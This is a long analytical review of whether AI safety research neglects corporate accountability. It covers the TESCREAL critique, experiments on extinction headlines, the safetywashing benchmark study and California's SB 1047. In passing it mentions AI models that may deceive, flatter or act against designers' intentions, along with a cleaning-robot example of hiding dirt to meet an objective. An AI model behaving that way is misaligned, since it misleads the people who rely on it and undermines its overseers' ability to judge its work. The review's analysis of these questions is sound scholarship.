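Lazar and Nelson assumed that companies would keep building more general systems. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why anyone wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Gebru had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models.

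Gebru and Torres begin with testing. Engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, because they know what it has to do and under what conditions. AGI has no agreed specification. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes, describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and nobody could write a complete test plan for that. Gebru and Torres conclude that no one can properly test such a system for safety, and that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead.

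Gebru and Torres argue that many people in AI treat AGI as an obvious goal because of seven related ideologies, known by the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these offer the prospect of transforming humanity through technology, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. According to the summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page maintained by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, eugenicists' racism, classism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The institute says the resulting systems harm marginalised people and centralise power, while their builders use the language of safety to evade accountability.

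The argument about testing is the more persuasive of the two, and it does not depend on the history. A developer can test a model for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but if it sells the same model for medicine, law and schoolwork, it cannot test for every use its customers will find. That limit supports holding developers responsible, since they chose to sell a product with no fixed purpose.

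The historical argument has met more resistance. Ozy Brennan and James Hughes, two writers sympathetic to some of the seven movements, object that the acronym treats rival philosophies as if they were one. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott give this some support. They compared effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and found "various and contested" ambitions even within that one movement. Torres offers a partial answer, writing that effective altruists imagine more or less the same future as effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. But people who hope for the same distant future can want opposite things from a company now. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and a central figure in rationalism, called in *TIME* for shutting advanced AI development down, a position that a developer would struggle to use to deflect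 criticism.

Even if Gebru and Torres are right that a belief descends from eugenics, that would not show the belief is false. Modern statistics also owes a great deal to eugenicists, and researchers still use regression analysis. The history could still explain which harms a group tends to overlook, but one would have to check that against what its members write and do.

Gebru and Torres also describe a somewhat different group from the safety researchers accused of neglect. Gebru studies the ideological roots of "some of the technologists" trying to build AGI, according to a TIME profile. Safety researchers share forums, friends and sometimes employers with those technologists, but a claim about the technologists doesn't automatically apply to those researchers. To prove neglect by framing, critics would need cases in which talk of safety helped a company escape a particular penalty or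 rule.

### How the safety community recruits and persuades

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, is a more descriptive study than Gebru and Torres's paper, which appeared in the same volume of the online journal *First Monday*. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. They call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. According to a talk announcement from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, their material comes from four kinds of activity.

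The first is online community-building, through web forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and decides to devote a career to reducing risks from AI. The second is forecasting. Members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely disaster is, and these estimates can make the work seem urgent to people choosing a career. The third is research papers, which turn the community's moral concerns into technical problems. Members often read them on the same forums. The fourth is prize competitions, which attract people from outside the field and let the sponsor choose the question.

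In the example, the student goes on to build language models at a technology company and in the evenings reads papers about making them safer. Nothing in the student's training or reading has led them to see the company itself as something to study. If that story is typical, the community could give companies little attention without anyone forbidding the subject, because newcomers learn early which problems count.

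But Ahmed and colleagues invented the student to illustrate their argument, and their study examines how priorities spread, not how often those priorities include companies. They also chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so they can't tell whether researchers in that field are more open to outside ideas. The same forums can spread criticism of companies as easily as technical work. Critch's essay on corporate ethics and geopolitics, for example, appeared on LessWrong. Transformer's view of this insularity is mixed, concluding that safety researchers escaped academia's problems by building their own institutions but may have lost some of its strengths.

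The study's findings about money also don't fit the tobacco comparison well. The largest sudden source of funds that Ahmed and colleagues describe is the Future Fund, which spent the cryptocurrency fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried and closed in 2022 when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Depending on a patron who shared the community's beliefs is different from depending on an AI developer, and the community survived the loss of his funding. Interviews might reveal whether members hold back criticism of companies, since people do not post about what they have decided not to say. Ahmed has begun an interview study, and the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) announced a talk in which she would present its first findings.

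### The case against longtermist priorities

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued for the distraction claim on philosophical grounds in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They wrote for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They say that they take long-term risks seriously and that future people matter, but they find three faults in how longtermists and effective altruists reason about AI.

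The first is technological determinism. If AGI is bound to arrive, the only question left is how to align it, and nobody asks which systems people want, who should build them or under what constraints. This is a good account of how framing can lead to neglect, because determinism leaves out a company's decision to build something. The examples are weaker. One is Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and is not a typical safety researcher. Another is Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown, which Loi and colleagues class as pessimistic determinism, though calling for a shutdown makes little sense if you consider AGI inevitable.

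The second fault is false precision. Longtermists multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and a trillion people might live in the future if humanity survives. The grant then saves a million lives on average, more than almost any hospital could. Loi and colleagues object that the probability comes from experts' opinions about something that has never happened, so a guess multiplied by an enormous number decides everything.

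The third fault, the illusion of neutrality, follows from the second. A calculation about extinction looks impartial because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. But a purely quantitative method will give little weight to dignity and human rights, which can't be converted into expected lives. One might add that it will also give little weight to company conduct, since the harm of an unaccountable decision is hard to quantify.

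These are serious objections to longtermism, but many arguments for worrying about AI do not depend on it. A one per cent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues can fairly object that the one per cent is a guess, but their own alternative is also speculative. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could stop countries cooperating, which could leave humanity unable to deal with existential threats. They call this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but offer no probability or study to support that. They concede that their claim that longtermists are biased against such complicated chains needs empirical research.

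Loi and colleagues argue that if AI stays controllable, business continues as usual, and if it becomes uncontrollable and kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Either way, a company loses nothing in the near term by worrying about extinction, and it can present itself as responsible while avoiding accountability for more immediate harm. This is true of worrying, and perhaps of research grants, but not of the remedies that some worried people propose, such as licences, compulsory audits or a halt to training, which would all cost a developer money long before any catastrophe.

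Loi and colleagues also give evidence of influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funded placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access to policymakers, but to show that the fellowship distracted Heinrich from the conduct of companies, one would need to know what Katz advised and whether Heinrich would otherwise have spent more time on that subject.

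AlgorithmWatch does the kind of research it recommends. Its staff have tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and have investigated data centres and the conditions of the workers who train AI. Critics say AI safety lacks this kind of research, but AlgorithmWatch's work also supports the safety researchers' reply that other people are doing it.

### How companies write about safety

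In the newest of these studies, *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which they finished collecting in July 2025. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results and removed irrelevant ones. The final collection contains 38 updates on policies and committees, 28 opinion pieces and 9 guides or research documents.

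De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, which examines how texts establish authority and make some arrangements seem natural. De read a random sample and drafted a list of codes (labels for passages), such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". De and Lima then each coded five more documents per company and revised the list. They did this twice before De coded the whole collection. A second set of codes covered style, including metaphors. The team then compared patterns across the documents and looked for what the companies had left out.

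They found that the companies spread responsibility widely. The companies accept much of it themselves, promising to test models before release, set up safety committees and keep revising their safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The companies ask users to follow usage policies, report problems and not trust models too much. They want governments to act promptly and keep rules narrow.

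De and colleagues find the documents vague about accountability. The companies rarely say who would face consequences for harm that has happened. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, because the wrong rules "might place unfair blame". The one clear penalty in the documents applies to users, since the companies' transparency reports list the accounts they have banned.

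The companies present the model mainly as a source of unpredictable danger. They warn that it may deceive people, flatter them or act against its designers' intentions, and OpenAI says that laboratory tests cannot reveal every way people will abuse its products. De and colleagues argue that this emphasis gives companies room for failure, since nobody can blame them for unforeseeable harms. In Google's version of the cleaning robot example, a manufacturer tells the robot to remove visible dirt as fast as possible, and the robot hides the dirt under the carpet. Google uses this to illustrate misalignment, although the manufacturer chose the objective.

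These findings support neglect by framing and agree with Singhal's reading of the companies' risk frameworks. The evidence has limits, some of which De and colleagues acknowledge. Their readings are interpretations, and they do not report how often each pattern occurs or how often the two coders agreed. They began with a definition of safety that already included accountability, so they were likely to find the companies' definition inadequate. They also did not compare AI companies with companies in other industries. Carmakers may write just as little on their websites about who pays after a crash, but courts hold them liable anyway. Some of the documents also contain evidence against neglect. The companies called enforceable rules on transparency necessary, and Google wrote that leaving the most transformative uses of AI to companies would be "undemocratic".

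The larger difficulty is that corporate communications are not safety research. De and colleagues say that the companies' framing also shapes the research community, but they rely for this on Ahmed and colleagues, who studied forums, forecasts, papers and prizes. That study did not trace ideas from company documents into researchers' work. Someone could trace them by checking whether researchers who cite the documents also adopt their account of who is responsible.

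## Safety researchers' replies and the evidence for them

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A month later, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Safety researchers and their allies have given four main replies to such criticism. The easiest to check is that talk of extinction does not distract people from present harms. They also say that AI safety is not a corporate plot, that others are better placed to study companies, and that nobody can hold a developer to account without technical tests.

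### What extinction headlines do to readers

If talk of extinction distracts people, those who hear more of it should care less about bias, job losses and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people from the online panel Prolific, each of whom took part in only one. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

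One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

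The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
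| AI can cause them | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The brackets give *p*-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses. A *p*-value measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 effects were zero, about three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

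Six of the seven effects are increases, including the only one that is clearly statistically significant. The exception is the drop in rated impact in May, which narrowly missed significance at the 5 per cent level. If the drop had recurred, it would have been real evidence of distraction, but the larger experiment in June found a small rise.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstated this study's result when it concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats the result as evidence that individual readers are not distracted, which leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

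The main reason for caution is that participants can rate every risk highly, while a Senate committee has limited time and may have to choose between rogue AI and hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their main analysis uses the ratings. Reading five headlines just before a questionnaire is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. And they tested concern about harms such as bias and misinformation, not the conduct of companies, so someone who read about extinction could blame developers less while worrying about deepfakes as much as before.

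Warnings of extinction might also have a drawback that the experiments could not detect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that these warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction are too weak to distract the public from much else, but campaigners who lead with them lose support they could have had for regulating companies.

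That finding may be out of date. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the company was gambling with people's lives. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling from Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in the following week than in the past year. Extinction warnings can evidently get people's attention, at least when the person giving them has just left a well-paid job.

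### Attention and money after the 2023 warnings

We can check what governments and foundations did once extinction was in the news, because they leave records. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the main American AI policy of that year, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, praised the order as comprehensive, though she had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts money and legislators' attention from existing ones. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on liability, workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes. In Britain, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

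The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already handling present harms.

Funding for work on present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced they would give more than $200 million to efforts on present harms.

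Google search data mostly support the same conclusion. From January 2022 to late 2023, after adjusting for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for Emily Bender, a linguist who criticises claims about AI. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and searches for copyright by 0.3. Most other topics showed no clear change. These associations are weak, and they show that one kind of search influenced the other only if no hidden cause moved both, which is hard to believe for a period with so much AI news.

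Copyright is an exception, because many people are trying to make developers pay, and their lawsuits have continued. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) puts the number of American copyright cases against AI companies at 142. He represents the plaintiffs in eight of them, and he still complains that science-fiction scenarios do not lead to realistic policy changes.

These records cannot show what would have happened without extinction in the news, which is what the distraction claim is about. Ford, for example, might have given twice as much that year. The bills are weak evidence about legislators' agendas, because introducing a bill takes a member of Congress little effort, while hearings and votes are scarce. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms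 harder to see, but neither the survey experiments nor the grant figures test that.

Nor does either study test how researchers choose their topics. A participant in an online survey is in a very different position from a doctoral student choosing between a thesis on the inner workings of models and one on corporate lobbying. If talk of extinction steers such students towards studying models, it could reduce the study of companies for decades without changing public opinion. On present evidence, the distraction claim is probably wrong about the public and unproven about legislators and researchers.

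### The smokescreen dispute of autumn 2026

The suspicion became cruder after Coxon's resignation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. For a possible motive, he cited the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who thought that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the government to ban open-source Chinese competitors in the name of safety. Both companies planned to go public, and Chinese firms had released models with many of the same abilities at a fraction of the cost.

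The American vice-president, JD Vance, had already voiced this suspicion in February 2025, when he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) had made the broader accusation that the industry's talk of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation.

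Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many safety researchers read, replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that all such stories are clearly false. He distinguishes three motives that cynics attribute to the companies: to advertise how powerful their products are, to draw attention away from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use, and to persuade governments that only a few well-connected firms can be trusted with AI. He makes three arguments against these stories.

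His first reply is that experts outside the big AI companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He also points to the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio became an activist that year. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried.

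This is strong evidence against the theory that the warnings are advertising, since most of these people have nothing to sell. It gives weaker support to Alexander's further claim that company staff are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, because he gives no separate figure for staff. Academics without company jobs may still take company grants, and about half of the professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla traced had taken them. Still, a grant from Google would not readily explain why an academic would tell a survey that AI might kill everyone.

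Alexander also argues that the leaders who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the leading laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

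This story is very strong evidence that Amodei is sincere. But it also describes commercial priorities taking precedence over safety inside a company, since Alexander adds that Brockman's faction usually won. Critics who want more research on how companies make decisions could cite it too.

The third argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". On 11 September Altman called off OpenAI's plan to go public that year, citing concern about safety, so the warnings do not look like a clever way to raise money. Anthropic, however, went public in November despite its own warnings. This argument is the weakest of the three because a warning can be both sincere and good for business, and companies sometimes adopt foolish plans.

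McNamee's theory predicts more specifically that the leading companies would favour restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against such restrictions. Mike Masnick reported at Techdirt that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list of signatories, and that OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after people noticed their absence. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick thought its proposals would prohibit everything that makes open models good. The theory therefore fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, although a company that believes powerful models are dangerous would also have an honest reason not to sign.

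Some of the suspicion came from within the industry. Johnston collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted the attacks on safety advocates into nine kinds, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult or linking AI safety with the "woke left". All nine increased sharply after Coxon resigned. Much of the traffic came from accounts tied to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the industry supports. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting this story, so he cannot say what share of all criticism they produced, and he also found critics with no known ties to industry. An argument is also not false just because an investor repeats it. Still, it is hard to believe that AI safety is a plot by "the industry" when part of the industry is campaigning against it.

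Alexander's arguments do not help against critics who accept that the warnings are sincere, as Karpf (2026) does in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He objects that each company thinks humanity's fate depends on its winning the race, and will therefore drop any promise that becomes inconvenient. Karpf is wrong to add that rationalists, the online community to which he assigns most of the safety field, want the industry to regulate itself, since Yudkowsky calls for the opposite, a shutdown.

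Matthew Petti's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026) also treats safety advocates' beliefs as sincere. It argues that fear of superintelligence leads them to support rules that would leave AI to an "unaccountable monopoly". Its main example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known safety advocates. In the happier one, the American government forces the laboratories to merge under presidential control. The scenarios are not policy proposals, but Armstrong and colleagues did recommend mergers, and Critch and Krueger had already raised Petti's worry from inside the field.

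Even if Alexander is right about everyone's motives, his reply doesn't answer most of the charge of neglect. A researcher can be sincere about extinction and never study a company, so sincerity has no bearing on whether the field gives companies enough attention. It also has little bearing on whether researchers depend on those companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Alexander's examples, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. His refusal is excellent evidence that he meant what he said. But the agreement still put financial pressure on him, and a colleague who shared his beliefs but needed the money might have signed it.

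### Whoever owns the model

Safety researchers who give the division-of-labour reply accept that most of their field studies models rather than companies, and think this is right. They argue that a model with the wrong goals is dangerous whether a monopoly, a charity or a government owns it, so somebody has to solve the technical problem whatever happens to the companies. They also argue that people do the most good by doing what they are best at. Suppose that in a year a machine-learning researcher can finish two useful studies of models or half a study of a company, while a competition lawyer can finish one study of a company and none of models. Together they would finish three studies a year if each specialised, but only one and three-quarters if each split the year equally between models and companies.

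The claim that ownership makes no difference is true only if nobody knows how to align the model. Otherwise, the owner decides how long to look for faults before release and what to do about any that are found. Some safety researchers' plans depend on these decisions. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander describes what he calls Plan C, for a world in which governments fail to agree on a pause. Companies that take alignment seriously try to stay ahead of those that don't. When their models are close to superintelligence, they stop advancing them and use their whole lead, perhaps six months, for alignment research. They then release their model just before the nearest careless rival catches up.

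Plan C works only if the right company is ahead, its managers actually stop when they should, and its alignment team is good enough to use the time gained. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that despite its careful tone, the plan amounts to the same thing as a nationalist race, in which the people who think they are the good side build dangerous AI quickly to get there before the bad side. Anyone who trusts humanity's future to a company's good character should want evidence about that character, even if they don't go as far as Buterin.

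Alexander prefers a global pause and offers Plan C as a fallback. But the fallback gives safety researchers a reason beyond their salaries to stay on good terms with the leading companies. He also rejects the view that employees who consider their company reckless are obliged to quit. If the neglect-through-dependence charge is right, people in this position will keep some criticism to themselves, possibly with the best of intentions.

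The argument from specialisation is stronger, provided that specialists read each other's work. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher commenting on the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe*, said he had seen little writing by advocates of regulation on how regulatory capture might increase existential risk. Some people in AI policy dispute this, saying their serious colleagues have considered these dangers, including the possibility that governments would be worse at alignment than companies. If Ngo is right, advocates of regulation have not learned enough from people who study how companies influence it.

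Dividing the work by specialism also fails where judging a company takes technical skill. A lawyer can find out whether a developer tested a model before release, but usually can't tell whether the tests were any good. If anyone does this technical part of studying companies, it will have to be safety researchers.

### Tests that a regulator could use

The last reply turns this into a positive case for technical work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines "technical AI governance" as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Such work can show where a government needs to intervene, assess whether a proposed measure would work, and provide ways to enforce it. The paper's 33 authors include Bengio, known for his warnings about catastrophe, and Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact.

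Suppose a law bans companies from releasing any model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. To enforce it, a regulator needs a test of whether a model helps substantially more than a search engine does, enough access to the model to run the test, and a way to confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed. Without these, the regulator must take the company's word that the model complies. Someone who designs such a test therefore helps to hold developers responsible, even if their paper never mentions a company.

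The reply holds only if the tests measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measure anything other than a model's general ability. If they do not, a company can raise its safety scores by training a larger model and announce the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, a narrower use of the word than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's.

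They first gave each model a capability score based on its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled the results so that, on every benchmark, the average model scored 0 and the spread was the same. The capability score is a weighted sum, *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂, where the *z*s are a model's rescaled results. The weights are chosen to spread the models' scores as widely as possible, provided that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component. For chat models it accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in results, which means that a model good at one of these benchmarks tends to be good at the rest. Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

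Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 per cent means the reverse order. They also compared the safety rankings with the amount of computation used in training. They treat any correlation under 40 per cent as low. For comparison, American students' mathematics scores on two entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5 per cent, and the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. The table gives the results for chat models. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

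| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% | 77.2% |
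| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking play in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

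The benchmarks for alignment, truthfulness and scalable oversight do badly at separating safety from general ability. Scalable oversight was one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", yet the two benchmarks researchers commonly used to study it more or less test general ability. A developer could have raised its scores on either by spending more on computation. The bias benchmarks, which belong as much to AI ethics as to AI safety, do much better. Stronger models scored worse on sycophancy, so a company could not have improved its score there just by making its model more capable.

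How a developer uses a benchmark matters too. The Brier score, which combines accuracy with how well a model's confidence matches its record, is reasonable for comparing two methods of adjusting a single model's confidence. Across different language models, however, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5 per cent, compared with only 20.1 per cent for a purer measure of whether confidence is justified. A company that reports the Brier score can therefore present a more accurate model as more honest about its uncertainty.

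Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind by name for reporting better results on one part of the BBQ bias benchmark as an improvement in safety. That part asks questions whose answers are clear from the text, and the benchmark includes it only for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on it correlate with capability at 76.8 per cent. Ren, Basart and several of their co-authors work at the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Here, safety researchers worried about extinction checked what a frontier developer told the public and found a problem that a competition lawyer would have struggled to spot.

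The study has limits. A high correlation shows that an improvement would probably have come anyway, but users still benefit when a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. They had only 26 chat models, several from the same families, and all are now more than two years old. A correlation can also change once developers begin training for a benchmark. The results give some support to the complaint that safety research is product development in disguise, but they can't show that this is true of the whole field, since most technical safety work does not consist of writing benchmarks.

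If technical work is to make accountability possible, each test needs checking before anyone writes it into a rule. If regulators had made TruthfulQA a condition of release in 2024, they would have rewarded the companies with the most computing power. A measure of sycophancy would have been safer, because bigger models did worse on it. Even with a safer test, somebody has to choose the pass mark and punish companies that miss it.

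## Liability, disclosure laws and lobbying, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Anthropic published a policy listing the dangers it would test for and the precautions it would take. Neither carried a penalty for noncompliance. The next year three advocacy groups sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made similar promises mandatory and let the state sue developers that broke them. That bill and its successors are a good test of the charge of neglect, because anyone drafting a law has to decide whom to punish and for what.

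### What SB 1047 asked of developers

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a small AI policy non-profit; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Teri Olle, who directs the economic group, said in a press release from Wiener's office that it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power". People worried about extinction and people worried about corporate power therefore both backed the bill.

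The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have inspected the company every year from 2026. A senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety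 incidents within 72 hours.

Suppose a company spent $200 million on computing power to train a model, and a criminal then used the model to shut down a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. California's attorney general could have sued the company for failing to take reasonable care. The court would have considered how good the company's protocol was, whether staff had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with similar models. If the company lost, it would have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of its computing cost, or $20 million, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. The attorney general could also have sought compensation and punitive damages.

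Several clauses dealt with ways companies avoid responsibility. A developer could not have used a contract to shift its liability onto customers. If a group of companies had arranged its corporate structure to escape liability, a court could have made all of them pay. Employees could have reported dangers to the state even when their employer had broken no law, and the company would have had to pass internal complaints to directors who were not implicated in them. A group that saw AI risk purely as a fault in models would have had little reason to support these clauses.

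The bill defined harm narrowly. It would not have covered a hiring tool that rejected thousands of qualified women, or a monopolist that overcharged hospitals. An earlier draft addressed market power by requiring developers and cloud providers to charge uniform prices. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the Action Fund's Calvin says Wiener removed this requirement after startups and larger companies complained.

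### Amendments and a veto

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of other business groups told legislators in a *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of adjustment could fix the bill, and asked for a national approach instead. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents also objected that the bill would concentrate AI in a few rich companies, although its cost thresholds exempted almost everyone else. It also reported the objection that the bill regulated models rather than their uses, which left developers afraid of liability for what their customers did.

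This second objection runs counter to the complaint by critics of AI safety that a focus on the model hides the company. In this dispute, focusing on the model meant holding its maker responsible, and the industry's allies wanted to talk about users instead.

Anthropic (2024) took a middle position in a letter that July. It said companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It rejected the comparison between an AI developer and a laptop maker, who cannot stop a terrorist from using the machine. Anthropic argued that a developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. But it did not want the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, because nobody yet knew which standards worked. It proposed that companies publish safety plans and decide for themselves what to include, that the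 state punish them for lying about those plans, and that a company share liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

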